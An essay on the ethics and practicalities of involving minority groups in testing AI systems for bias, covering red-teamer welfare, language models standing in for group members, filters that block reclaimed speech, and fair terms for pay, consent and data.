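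People who take annotation jobs online often don't know what they will see. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such jobs, nearly all in the United States. Of these, 17 had used hate speech in their tasks and 16 had used biased or stereotyped material. They had no common standard for warnings. Some described the risk precisely, while others mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" or only added keywords such as "toxicity". One designer told workers they could leave at any time, but those who left early lost their pay.

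Some designers kept warnings vague because they feared that a clear warning would put workers off or influence their answers. One designer chose not to filter for workers willing to see sensitive material, in order to recruit people who would react to it.

Protecting the data is a legitimate concern, but it doesn't justify hiding the risk from workers. A designer can tell them that a task contains insults about Muslims without saying which items do or how the research team would rate them. Poor warnings can also damage the data. One designer noticed that workers who hadn't been adequately warned gave short, vague answers more often.

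Oversight was also weak. All the academic designers said their ethics boards had exempted their studies from the stricter rules for research on people. One industry designer said breaking the company's guidelines on informing workers would have no consequences. Another had stopped asking workers for feedback, believing that they exaggerated their complaints.

Even designers who wanted feedback could fail to hear from the workers they had hurt most. On one platform, workers got a feedback form only if they finished the task. Suppose 100 people start a task and 20 leave because the material upsets them. If 4 of the 80 who finish report distress, the designer sees a distress rate of 5%, but the true rate is 24%.

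### Ways to lower the burden

Kim and colleagues used screening, a time limit, monitoring, a breathing exercise and a debriefing together, so their study can't show which helped. The case for each safeguard rests partly on reasoning and on research about content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media.

**Screening** protects people who are already at high risk, but a strict rule could exclude many others. In *STAR*, about a third of participants reported anxiety and 16% reported depression. Screening may also remove people who know a stereotype well because it has hurt them badly. It collects sensitive health data, which a team should delete once it has chosen its participants.

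**Limiting exposure** helps each person but spreads the work over more of the group. Suppose a team has 600 outputs, wants two group members to judge each one, and expects each judgement to take two minutes. The work takes 40 hours. Five people could finish it in a day, but a limit of 45 minutes per person would require 54 people. If the group is small, the limit may force the team to test less.

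The techniques that help with disturbing pictures, such as showing them in greyscale, don't work for text, but teams can change the task instead. Kim and colleagues suggest also giving red-teamers credit for getting good answers from the chatbot, so that they can do well without getting themselves insulted. The good answers would also be useful, because participants complained that the chatbots' safe replies were repetitive.

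Counselling should be available, but a team can't judge the need for it by how many people use it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise claims that red-teaming events were safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. People may avoid counselling because of stigma, fear for their jobs or pressure to meet targets. A better check is to ask everyone, including those who leave early, about distress before the task, straight after it and some weeks later.

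Paying people in full when they stop early is probably the cheapest protection. In the Korean study, it meant paying one person for ten minutes of work they didn't do.

**Sharing the work with outsiders** could remove much of the group's exposure. In *STAR*, in-group red-teamers were no better than others at getting the model to break the rule they were targeting. Kim's participants drew on their own experience and believed it helped them find faults that outsiders would miss, but no outsiders took part for comparison. For now, the evidence favours having out-group staff do most of the work of provoking the model and asking group members what the team should look for.

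Outsiders can also sort the results. Suppose they label 150 of 1,000 outputs clearly stereotyped, 600 seemingly harmless and 250 doubtful. Group members then judge the 250 doubtful outputs and a random 100 of the seemingly harmless ones, which makes 350 instead of 1,000. If they find no stereotypes in those 100, the 600 probably contain at most about 18 (3%). If they find several, the team should give them the other 500 as well.

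This moves some of the distress to other people, who need protection too. Red-teamers of any background may have to imagine themselves as racists or harassers. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. Handing the work to interns who can't refuse it would only change who bears the burden.

**Automation** can reduce the number of insults that people have to read, since models can write test prompts and score the answers. Eleven of the red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available to them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the red-teamers' complaints about accuracy may be out of date. But someone still has to label harmful examples to train and check the tools that are supposed to spare people from reading them. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation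 can make these workers easier to overlook and divert money from their support.

### Can a language model stand in for group members?

A developer could go further and tell a model to answer as a member of the group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities, including Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For each identity, some participants belonged to the group and answered as themselves, while others imitated it without belonging to it. The researchers measured whether the models' answers were more like those of the group's members or those of the imitators.

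They used six measures of similarity and four models, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. When asked what life was like for people with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One likely reason is that online text seldom states who wrote it, and when it does mention an identity, the writer may well be an outsider describing the group.

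The models' answers also varied less than people's did, on nearly every measure and for every model. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned having one's pronouns ignored, while real participants described a much wider range of experiences. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's answers, the answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

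Wang and colleagues blame this flattening partly on the way models learn from text, and expect newer models trained in the same way to share it. That explanation looks incomplete. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is how often answer $a$ follows in the training text and $q(a)$ is the probability that the model gives it. This is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the variety in its training text. Later training, which makes chatbots more helpful and cautious, may do more to narrow their answers. The researchers themselves suspect this of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If so, newer models could be more or less varied depending on how their developers trained them.

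The results for labelling tasks were more favourable to models. When asked to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively, models didn't give answers noticeably closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to group members' own answers, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Wang and colleagues accept that models can sometimes supplement people, for example where the material would distress them. But they tested toxicity with only three messages, and only for differences between racial groups.

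All four models date from 2023 and newer ones have replaced them, but later studies still found problems. In 2024, Felkner and colleagues tried using GPT-3.5 to turn a survey of Jewish people into a benchmark for antisemitism, and found the quality unacceptable. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave a newer model detailed information about individual Americans and had it predict their answers in 19 studies. The correlation with people's real answers was only about 0.2, and the predictions were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. Another 2025 study, which Munir and colleagues cite, found that a model predicted someone's labels much better from that person's earlier labels than from their demographic traits. A model may therefore reduce the number of labels each annotator has to provide, but it needs some from real people first.

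None of this settles how well the models of late 2026 would do, so a team should test the one it plans to use. It could have 30 group members judge a sample of outputs, then compare their answers with the model's. It should look at disagreement as well as averages. If 60% of the members call an output a stereotype and 40% don't, the entropy of their answers is 0.97 bits. If the model labels it a stereotype every time, the entropy of its answers is 0, and they don't show that the group is divided.

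### When a filter blocks a group's own speech

Labels can also do harm after release, when developers use them to train filters. A toxicity filter estimates how likely people are to find a text offensive and blocks the text if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Such filters wrongly flag African American English, the joking insults that some queer people exchange, and even words such as "queer". They can hinder reclamation, in which a group takes back a word that others have used against it.

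*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024), by Google DeepMind researchers and a colleague, describes a chatbot that let users overrule its filter. It showed answers scoring below 0.35 as usual and blocked those scoring 0.7 or more. For scores in between, it named the suspect phrases and asked whether the user wanted to see the answer, and then whether to filter similar ones in future.

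They tried it on 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind and analysed the results from 27. Participants always chose to see the answer, and in 68% of cases they chose to change the filter for later messages. The average conversation set off the filter 2.4 times, compared to 4.8 with an ordinary filter. Usability scores rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100, although participants found it hard to change the chatbot's answers the way they wanted.

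This shows that some users like having the choice, but not that it helps marginalised people, because Chien and colleagues didn't ask about participants' backgrounds and recruited from groups interested in responsible AI.

Personal settings also leave the people whom the filter fails to correct its mistakes. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2% of answers in standard English and 6% in African American English. Someone who gets 50 answers a day would have to review one mistake if the answers were in standard English and three if they were in African American English. Changing their own settings would not fix the filter for other users.

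A developer could combine these decisions and unblock a phrase for everyone once many people have unblocked it for themselves. But people who use a slur as an insult would unblock it too, and members of a group often disagree about reclaimed words. Paid reviewers from the group could check the most common phrases in context and leave the disputed ones to personal settings.

Ordinary complaint buttons give users even less influence. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who click "thumbs down" in ChatGPT can't see how their feedback reaches the designers. Developers should tell users what changed because of their reports. They also shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as proof that the filter works, because users who give up don't file reports. Regularly checking a random sample of blocked answers would find mistakes that nobody had appealed.

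## What is owed to the people who are asked to help

Members of a minority group seldom cause a model's bias against them, but the company that built the model often needs their data or judgement to remove it. Some writers think the builders should bear the burden of this work because the fault is theirs. Others think that asking for help can itself be a wrong, that taking part can give people power they lacked, or that a group is free to refuse.

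### Making the builders pay

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the provider of software that predicts reoffending (or, in some cases, the authority that uses it) should be legally liable for the harm it causes. The software harms people by wrongly rating them as high-risk, and a disproportionate number of them come from marginalised groups. They can't improve the software themselves, and the provider, which can, has little reason to do so unless it is liable for the harm.

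People who are harmed could in theory organise and demand a repair, but they are numerous and have few resources. Suppose a fault costs each of 2,000 people $50 a year and a repair costs $60,000. The repair is worthwhile, because the harm comes to $100,000 a year. But no victim would spend $60,000 to save $50 a year, and the company saves money by doing nothing. If the company had to pay for the harm, repairing the fault would be cheaper than leaving it.

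*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) reports an opposing view, that it is unreasonable to make decision-makers pay for removing injustice. On this view, reparations should do that instead, and a lender shouldn't have to ignore accurate statistics even if they result from past wrongs. The objection has some force when the predictions are accurate, since the lender didn't create the income gap. It is much weaker when the system is wrong. A face search that confuses one Black man with another is a faulty product. A company whose chatbot repeats old prejudices didn't invent them, but it chose the training text and sells the result.

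Making a company liable for bias doesn't determine who does the work of reducing it, though. A company that faces damages might press harder for a group's data, and the group won't necessarily benefit. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) applies the justice principle of the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, which concerns who should receive the benefits of research and who should bear its burdens. Developers seek pictures of racial minorities to reduce bias in image systems, but the same communities suffer when the improved systems make predictive policing possible.

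### When the request is itself a wrong

In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses the title phrase for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. The explaining is unpaid, emotionally tiring and often unacknowledged, and it takes time the person would rather spend on something else. Berenstain counts that time as a loss even if the listener learns something and becomes an ally.

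Refusing also carries risks. In one of Berenstain's examples, a stranger touches the hair of a Black woman named Amina, who tells her not to. Amina's companion asks why she was so rude. She can give him a tiring lesson on why the gesture was racist, or decline and risk confirming the stereotype of the angry Black woman. People who do explain are often doubted and then asked to explain more. In another example, a graduate student says that sexism affected her department's fellowships. A male student demands her reasons and then dismisses them, though he would have been more likely to believe another man.

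In 1994 Amado Padilla coined the term "cultural taxation" for a similar burden in universities, the extra service they expect of ethnic minority staff, such as representing their group on committees. Cecil Canton's article *The “cultural taxation” of faculty of color in the Academy* notes that institutions may gain praise from this work but don't usually reward it. The definition in FORRT's glossary entry *Cultural taxation* includes educating members of majority groups, the work that Berenstain describes. Ortiz Hernández and Islam (2025), in *Resiliency as an Early Career Researcher*, use "minority tax" for similar burdens on young scientists.

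This could happen in AI. Suppose a company asks its only Deaf engineer to look over a captioning tool when she has a minute. She has her own deadlines, refusing would look uncooperative, and when she reports a fault, her colleagues want proof that other Deaf people would mind. Someone who answers an advertisement, knows what the task involves and is properly paid is in a different position. Berenstain accepts in a footnote that marginalised people can genuinely choose to teach others about their oppression, so the argument is not against all participation.

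Berenstain holds that people who don't experience an oppression can learn about it only from the testimony of those who do, so somebody still has to testify. Part of Berenstain's answer to this difficulty is that the explanations usually exist already and the privileged haven't bothered to use them. For a team testing a chatbot, this is a good reason to read published lists of stereotypes and old complaints before asking anyone for more. But the team will sometimes have to ask, because a new model can produce insults that nobody has written about.

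### Taking part as a source of power

The same work can hurt people and make them proud. Berenstain quotes Manissa McCleave Maharawal, who found explaining privilege to a white man tiring and painful but sometimes exhilarating, and was always proud that she could now say these things. The Korean students who red-teamed chatbots for Kim and colleagues had similarly mixed reactions.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that people who live with a technology know things its designers don't. It adds that they can gain skills and contacts by contributing, and that if they also make the decisions, they can direct the technology towards their own needs.

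In Masakhane, a community working on African languages, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online, voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles, from supplying sentences to building models. They produced 46 translation benchmarks, from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that outsiders would otherwise shape the future of the language. Any technology built from the data has to benefit Māori people first.

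Both cases are encouraging, but they offer little support to a company that invites people to a test it has already designed, because these communities chose their own question. Birhane and colleagues describe how Scandinavian researchers in the 1970s and 80s used participation to give workers more control over their jobs, while large American companies used it to make better office products at lower cost. The American approach didn't require that the people who helped gain anything. Companies can profit even from Masakhane's work, because its data is open.

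### Refusing to help

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) argues that Black people shouldn't want the bias against them in face recognition corrected. Hassein says that the people who use it on a large scale will mostly be oppressors, above all the police, and that technology under police control won't benefit Black people. On this view, more accurate recognition will mainly make them easier to watch, while poor recognition hides them a little for now. Hassein would rather demand that police be banned from using such unreliable tools.

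This works better for some errors than for others. A camera that fails to detect a face hides the person, but a false match sends police after someone they had no reason to stop. The British test found far more false matches for Black volunteers than for White ones. The group loses nothing by refusing to help if the police accept a ban, but the refusal harms innocent members of the group if the police keep using the system.

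In *R-Words*, Tuck and Yang (2017) defend refusal in research generally, drawing mainly on the experience of Indigenous peoples. They begin from three claims: researchers invite oppressed people to speak only about their pain, universities don't deserve some kinds of knowledge, and research may not be the remedy a problem needs. They list cases where it isn't, such as a study meant to persuade people closed to its message or to legitimise what a community already knows. Similarly, a company that already knows its chatbot insults a group doesn't need to ask 20 more members of that group to read the insults.

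Refusal can also protect a culture. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reads the UN declaration on Indigenous rights as implying that Indigenous peoples should be involved in any project that collects their language, and asks developers to respect communities that don't want it digitised. *Ask before you Build* (2025), on AI meant to combat human trafficking, proposes a process for deciding, before any design work, whether a system should exist. Refusing one project can still leave room for another. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, described in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), combines 32 refusals with commitments to work with minoritised people with their consent and give them something in return.

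When a group refuses to take part, the data about it will be missing. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) criticises researchers who create the same gap by discarding small groups or merging them into larger ones, a habit with "high potential for harm". A group that refuses has at least made its own decision, but an auditor will lack the data in either case.

### If outsiders do all the work

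If a group is spared the work of identifying AI bias, other people decide what counts as a stereotype about it. Tuck and Yang quote the writer bell hooks, who summed up the attitude of academics as "I can talk about you better than you can speak about yourself". An outsider may miss a prejudice about caste, or ban a word that the group has reclaimed.

Dividing the work with outsiders, as described earlier, answers this objection. If group members choose what to test and decide the doubtful cases, they keep control of the definition while working far fewer hours. This also addresses Berenstain's complaint about wasted energy.

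### What payment can't buy

Paying people for their help doesn't give them back control over how it is used. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) describes a wrong in which a marginalised group's ideas become popular but lose their connection to the people who developed them, and then mostly benefit the powerful. If Deaf participants explain why certain phrases demean them, and a company sells the explanations to other developers as its own safety guidelines, the company has wronged them in this way even if it paid them well. To avoid this, it would have to credit them and let them limit how it uses their work.

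Payment can also attract people who need the money too much to refuse. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, discusses the $5 gift cards that homeless Black people received for face scans. It connects the case to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

Paying less wouldn't help, because someone with rent due would then do the same work for less. It would be better to offer a harmless task, such as checking spelling, at the same rate. Anyone who still prefers to judge insults probably has a reason other than money. The company buys some spelling checks it didn't need, but knowing that people had a choice is worth the expense.

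### Who gets into the room

A company that decides to listen to a minority group will usually hear from the group's more fortunate members. Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* calls this "elite capture", meaning that a group's most advantaged people control its agenda and resources. Táíwò is a Black philosopher whose Nigerian parents entered the United States as skilled workers. A journalist once offered to hand a story over to Táíwò about a kind of poor neighbourhood that neither of them had lived in. The education that put Táíwò in touch with journalists had also made Táíwò's life unlike those of the people in the story.

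The distortion can be large. If 10% of a group have degrees, and a company recruits a panel through professional contacts so that each graduate is 20 times as likely to join as a non-graduate, graduates will make up about 69% of the panel. If 20% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates find a joke about manual workers demeaning, then 56% of the group objects to it but only about 32% of the panel does, so the panel would pass it.

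Táíwò's second complaint is that deference to people who have suffered places on them alone a responsibility that everyone should share. It also depends on the assumption that suffering has taught them something, and often it hasn't. As Táíwò puts it, "oppression is not a prep school". This raises doubts about choosing annotators for their painful experiences.

Táíwò proposes that people build new institutions around a concrete goal, not that companies stop listening. Residents of Flint, Michigan, did this when their tap water turned discoloured and foul-smelling and officials insisted it was safe. They recruited scientists with laboratories and gave their neighbours sample kits, and together they proved the officials' report fraudulent. The residents knew something was wrong, the scientists could measure it, and neither group had to defer to the other. For a stereotype test, a similar approach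 would mean random or at least varied recruitment, and checking a panel's verdicts against a wider sample of the group.

### When one member's consent exposes the rest

The Havasupai, a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, let a researcher at Arizona State University collect their blood for a study of diabetes. Tuck and Yang recount that the researcher and her students also used the blood to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins. Some results contradicted the tribe's own knowledge, on which it based its land claims. The tribe eventually won a settlement from the university.

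Honest consent forms wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Relatives share DNA, so someone who agrees to share theirs also reveals information about their family. Tuck and Yang argue that stories are similar, and that individual permission treats collective knowledge as private property. Voice recordings also affect people who didn't consent, because a few hundred volunteers' recordings can help a system recognise everyone who shares their accent.

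Requiring every member's consent is impractical for a large group. If each of 2,000 members had a one in 1,000 chance of objecting, and any objection were final, the project would fail about 86% of the time. A tribe can let its council decide, but bisexual people and wheelchair users have no council, and a body that claimed to speak for them could end up serving its leading members.

It seems best to separate individual permission from collective permission. Each person decides about their own data, and nobody can overrule a refusal. If the community has a legitimate representative body, that body also decides about uses that affect people who never took part. If it has none, the company should run only tests that reveal nothing about non-participants. It could compile a list of insulting chatbot answers, for example, but not build a voice recogniser that works on the whole community.

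### Consultation for show

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", which makes a project look fairer than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People do some of the work without noticing, as when users of Google Maps produce the movement data behind its traffic predictions. Consultation is brief and can be just for show. Some cities, for example, require public workshops before they issue building permits, but the experts who run them may ignore what people recommend. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this while they seek profit and growth.

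As a product spreads, a design shaped with one community soon reaches others that nobody consulted. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) addresses this problem in foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. It proposes that charities, unions or local governments own a middle layer between the general model and each local product. Patient groups could pool speech recordings and lists of known harms for all medical transcription tools. A clinic could then use their audit without asking the same patients again, and its own patients could still reject the tool. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it acknowledges that powerful organisations could co-opt the middle layer and that the work would still take time from people who have little to spare.

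Before a company consults anyone, it can test its sincerity by writing down which answers would change its plans. If it can't think of any, it shouldn't hold the consultation. Some decisions also aren't the company's to make. Birhane and colleagues argue that consultations run by private companies can't replace democratic politics on matters such as law enforcement, however well the companies run them.

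### What fair terms would mean

Terms that put a group's interests at the centre would have to meet four conditions:

1. The group gains more than it bears.
2. The burdens are spread widely, and the company pays for them.
3. Members can change the question, including by asking whether the system should exist.
4. Refusing costs them nothing.

Whether the outcome meets the first condition depends on what one compares it with. A polite chatbot is a gain for Roma people compared with one that insults them, but compared with the chatbot everyone else already has, it only removes a fault. If the builders are responsible for that fault, as the argument for liability holds, the second comparison is the right one, and the company can't treat fewer insults as a reward for its Roma testers.

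The same point decides who must receive payment. Let $c_i$ be the burden on person $i$, $p_i$ the pay and other returns that they get for helping, and $b_i$ what they gain when the system improves. A company might check only that the group comes out ahead:

$$\sum_i (p_i + b_i - c_i) > 0$$

This can hold even if 20 people do all the work for nothing, because everyone else enjoys $b_i$ for free. Each contributor also needs $p_i \ge c_i$, without counting $b_i$. Nobody can put an exact price on distress, so the inequality can help identify who has been left out of pocket but can't be calculated exactly.

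It is hard for a company to let people refuse without any consequences. It can make sure that nobody loses a job, a payment or access to the service by saying no, but it can't test a system accurately without data. The company can accept the consequences of missing data itself, for example by not using the system for decisions about a group it hasn't been able to test it on, because the right to refuse means little if the system is used on that group anyway.

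These conditions would address part of the European Disability Forum's complaint about unpaid data extraction, since EU law requires neither payment nor a say in the question.

### Two designs for one test

The company described earlier wants to know whether its chatbot repeats stereotypes about Roma people. Provoking the chatbot and collecting 1,000 answers takes 30 hours of work. The company also wants two people to judge each answer, which takes each of them two minutes.

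In a design that the company controls, 40 Roma people do all the work. The company chooses the categories, gives a $25 voucher to those who finish and keeps the labels for any later use. In a joint design, a varied panel of 12 Roma people first decides what to test and how the company may use the results, which takes each member three hours. Outsiders then provoke the chatbot and sort its answers. Another 32 Roma people judge the 250 doubtful answers and 100 chosen at random from those that seem harmless, in sessions of under 45 minutes. Everyone earns $30 an hour, and anyone may switch to a harmless task for the same pay.

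| Who | Bears, company's design | Gains, company's design | Bears, joint design | Gains, joint design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma participants | 97 hours provoking the chatbot or judging its answers | About $10 an hour, if they finish | 59 hours, of which 23 are spent judging answers | $30 an hour and a say in the test |
| Other Roma people | The risk that the company reuses the labels against their interests | A better chatbot, if the company acts | The risk that the panel doesn't speak for them | A better chatbot, if the company acts, and limits on reuse |
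| Outside workers | Nothing | Nothing | 63 hours, mostly reading or provoking insults | $30 an hour |
| The company | $1,000 | Labels it can use freely, and the right to say that it consulted people | About $3,700, and some control | Evidence about the stereotypes that Roma people themselves care about |

The joint design costs the company about $2,700 more, a trivial sum for a firm that sells a chatbot. The company probably cares more about losing control. The panel might say that the stories are fine and that the real problem is a landlord who uses the chatbot to screen tenants. Nobody could have raised that problem in the other design.

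Neither design guarantees that the company will fix anything.

### Where the positions can't be reconciled

All four positions condemn compelled, unpaid work, and none justifies a company in making the group bear the burden of repairs. Berenstain and Birhane's team also disagree less than they seem to. Berenstain objects to coerced teaching and Birhane's team admire self-organised projects, so work that people freely choose satisfies both.

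Liability and refusal conflict more deeply, because a liability rule lets a company go ahead as long as it pays for the harm. For the Māori speakers who kept their recordings from companies, no payment would have made up for losing control of the language. Hassein objects to police face search itself, and so would likewise reject even the most generous terms for improving it. But someone who has spent a night in a cell after a false match might reasonably want the software fixed before anyone argues about the politics.

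Members of the same group can disagree about whether to contribute their voices, and no contract will satisfy all of them. A company can, however, consider which mistake it could undo. A community that withholds its voices can offer them later, but it can't get them back out of a trained model. If waiting does little harm, the company should side with the people who refuse. If the system is already hurting people, waiting prolongs the harm, so the operator should switch it off or test it with a few willing volunteers.

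## Agreeing terms with a group and checking that they are kept

A group can't hold a company to a promise of fair pay and a say in the company's plans unless someone writes down what would count as breaking it. A useful agreement therefore specifies a number, a date or a named person for each term.

Suppose a company is developing an app that translates hospital messages into sign language, and wants 24 Deaf people to help it find mistakes. Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* that New Zealand's sign-language board wants more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to help develop such technology. Its chair, Catherine Greenwood, sees a very high risk from mistakes in healthcare and in court, and thinks anyone who learns signs from AI should find out who made it: "Have Deaf people themselves been involved? Are they using the right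 signs?"

### Two guides to what an agreement should contain

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published the CARE principles in 2019. The Alliance wrote them in response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for researchers on making data easy to find, combine and reuse. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles and still harm the people it describes. The table shows how the company could turn each CARE principle into a term for its app.

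| CARE principle | Meaning | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The group gains from its data | Deaf organisations get the app free |
| Authority to control | The group governs data about it | A Deaf association decides who may use the videos |
| Responsibility | Users of the data support the group and account for what they do | The company trains Deaf testers and reports to the association every year |
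| Ethics | People's rights and wellbeing come first, including in future uses | The company asks again before any new use |

CARE is a good checklist of aims, but it sets no deadlines or penalties, so a company could claim to follow it while offering very little. It also assumes that a group has collective rights and some way of making decisions together, which many minority groups lack.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, offers more detailed guidance on data about group membership. Its *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (McCullough and Villeneuve, 2025) list baseline requirements and much more ambitious recommendations for each stage of handling the data, from planning to deletion.

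| Issue | Baseline requirement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the test | Learn the group's views indirectly, for example from published research | Involve members directly |
| Withdrawing consent | Possible at certain points | Possible at any point |
| Reporting results | Publish them in a way that reaches participants | Discuss them with participants |
| Bias that the team can't correct | Try to reduce it | Stop the system |

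A company that met only the baseline could plan its test without speaking to anyone in the group, then keep using a system it had failed to fix. When a company says it follows the guidance, the group should ask which column of practices it follows. The practices come from a literature review and discussions among experts, not from a comparison of projects that did and didn't use them.

### Who is invited and who speaks for whom

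Some groups already have an organisation that can speak for them. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand jointly own Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that also develops language software. Its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions on its future. According to Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025), they wanted it to nurture the region's form of Māori and to use new technology to help the language survive. Members of the five tribes can therefore see who gave Te Hiku Media its purpose.

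Deaf people often have a national association, but its active members may be older or better connected than most, so it makes sense for the company to negotiate the use of the videos with the association but recruit the 24 testers separately. Drawing them at random from all volunteers would be fairer than relying on the company's contacts. However, a random draw of 24 would have about a 29% chance of including nobody from a subgroup that makes up 5% of the volunteers. The agreement can reserve places for such subgroups, for example Deaf people with impaired vision. Two places for each subgroup are better than one, because then nobody has to speak for the whole subgroup alone.

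Official records may not help with recruitment. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, compared with 16% of the whole population. Statisticians later added people from other government files.

The arrangement is failing if the same few people turn up at every consultation, or if the company can't say which parts of the group are missing.

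### Who sets the question

A company may call a system fair if it is equally accurate for everyone, while the people who use it care more about whether it helps them. McCullough and Villeneuve recommend agreeing on a definition of fairness before collecting data. For instance, the developers of a sign-language app might want to count wrong signs, while Deaf patients might care mostly about mistakes in medicine doses.

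Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers, has tried letting group members examine a system's purpose as well as its output. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop at the EurIPS conference in 2025. The 16 queer participants formed four groups, and the organisers gave each group one case:

- a mental-health chatbot for young queer people
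- a free chatbot that uses what people tell it to choose advertisements
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images
- the work of people who label hateful posts

The groups had 30 minutes to list possible harms and work out where in a system's development each one began. In all four cases, they traced harms to the way developers define the problem and collect the data. A chatbot trained on therapists' conversations could learn from a profession that long treated queerness as an illness. Participants asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" means. They also objected to making annotators choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", since someone unfamiliar with drag might label a performance harmful. They traced the advertising chatbot's harms to its business model.

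They did accept, though, that a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone who can't safely see a therapist.

Pranav and colleagues admit that this was a small trial. All the participants came from one conference and had a background in AI, and nobody recorded which parts of the queer community they belonged to. Every group followed the worksheet through the same stages of development, which may explain some of their agreement. Because the groups discussed types of system rather than actual products, they could say where a harm was likely to begin, but not what any particular developer had done wrong.

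The organisers also didn't compare the workshop with an ordinary audit, so although it shows that people with no training in auditing can raise sensible concerns in half an hour, it doesn't show that they notice faults other auditors would miss. To test this, researchers could give the same product to a team of group members and a team of ordinary auditors, and count the confirmed faults each team finds.

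It makes sense for a company to ask the group early, because a plan is easier to change than a finished product. If the questions in the company's final report are exactly the same as those in its first proposal, the group probably had no influence over them.

### Pay and care: a worked budget

Suppose the 24 testers attend six two-hour sessions at $50 an hour. Their pay for those 288 hours comes to $14,400, which is less than half the cost of doing the work properly, as this invented budget shows.

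| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six sessions | 24 people × 12 hours × $50 | $14,400 |
| Preparation | 24 people × 3 hours × $50 | $3,600 |
| Travel and childcare | 24 people × 7 meetings × $25 | $4,200 |
| Counselling | 24 hours × $120 | $2,880 |
| Interpreters for the company's hearing staff | 2 people × 14 hours × $80 | $2,240 |
| Translating the agreement and results into signed videos | Fixed price | $1,500 |
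| An adviser chosen by the testers | 15 hours × $150 | $2,250 |
| Reporting back | A seventh meeting ($2,400) and a written report ($1,000) | $3,400 |
| **Total** | | **$34,470** |

A company that sets aside only $14,400 will have to cut something, and reporting back is the easiest to drop because it comes last. The total also leaves out staff time and the cost of fixing the problems the testers find, and a company with no money for those fixes isn't ready to start.

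Each tester would earn $850, which could reduce some testers' means-tested benefits. The company should warn them before they sign and, where the rules allow, let them choose when they are paid. Testers who have to view insulting material also need the protections described earlier for red-teamers.

The money pays for learning what to test. A group of 24 people is too small to give a precise error rate, because the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about ±20 percentage points.

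Late payment is a warning sign. So is a payment record that lists only people who attended every session, because it suggests that those who left early were not paid.

### What is collected and when it is deleted

Apple lets people in some American states store their official identity cards on their iPhones, and wanted to know whether some groups had more trouble adding them. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes the test. Users chose whether to take part, and Apple told them in plain language what data they would provide. Their phones did part of the analysis, so Apple didn't have to gather everyone's details in one place. Apple also added random noise to protect individuals, and kept the data for no more than 90 days.

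These are good privacy terms, but the experts the Partnership on AI convened to discuss the method concluded that it wasn't enough by itself. Like encryption, it can't correct bad categories. Apple, one of the organisation's partners, supplied the details of the test.

Deleting data too early can also be a mistake, because, as McCullough and Villeneuve warn, a team may then have to collect it again and burden the same people twice. This is a particular problem for the sign-language app, because the testers' videos show their faces. The company could keep the videos until it has checked its repairs, then delete them within 90 days of that check. If it wants to keep some examples for later tests, it can pay one signer to record them again, so that it no longer needs videos of the other 23.

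The agreement should also set a final deletion date that applies even if the repairs are late. The company breaks this term if, by that date, nobody can confirm in writing that it has deleted its backups and its contractors' copies.

### Who owns the data and the results

Te Hiku Media describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of its recordings, with duties to the speakers and their families. It doesn't claim to own the recordings. The Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly wants data to stay in Māori hands, where people would look after it instead of owning it (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

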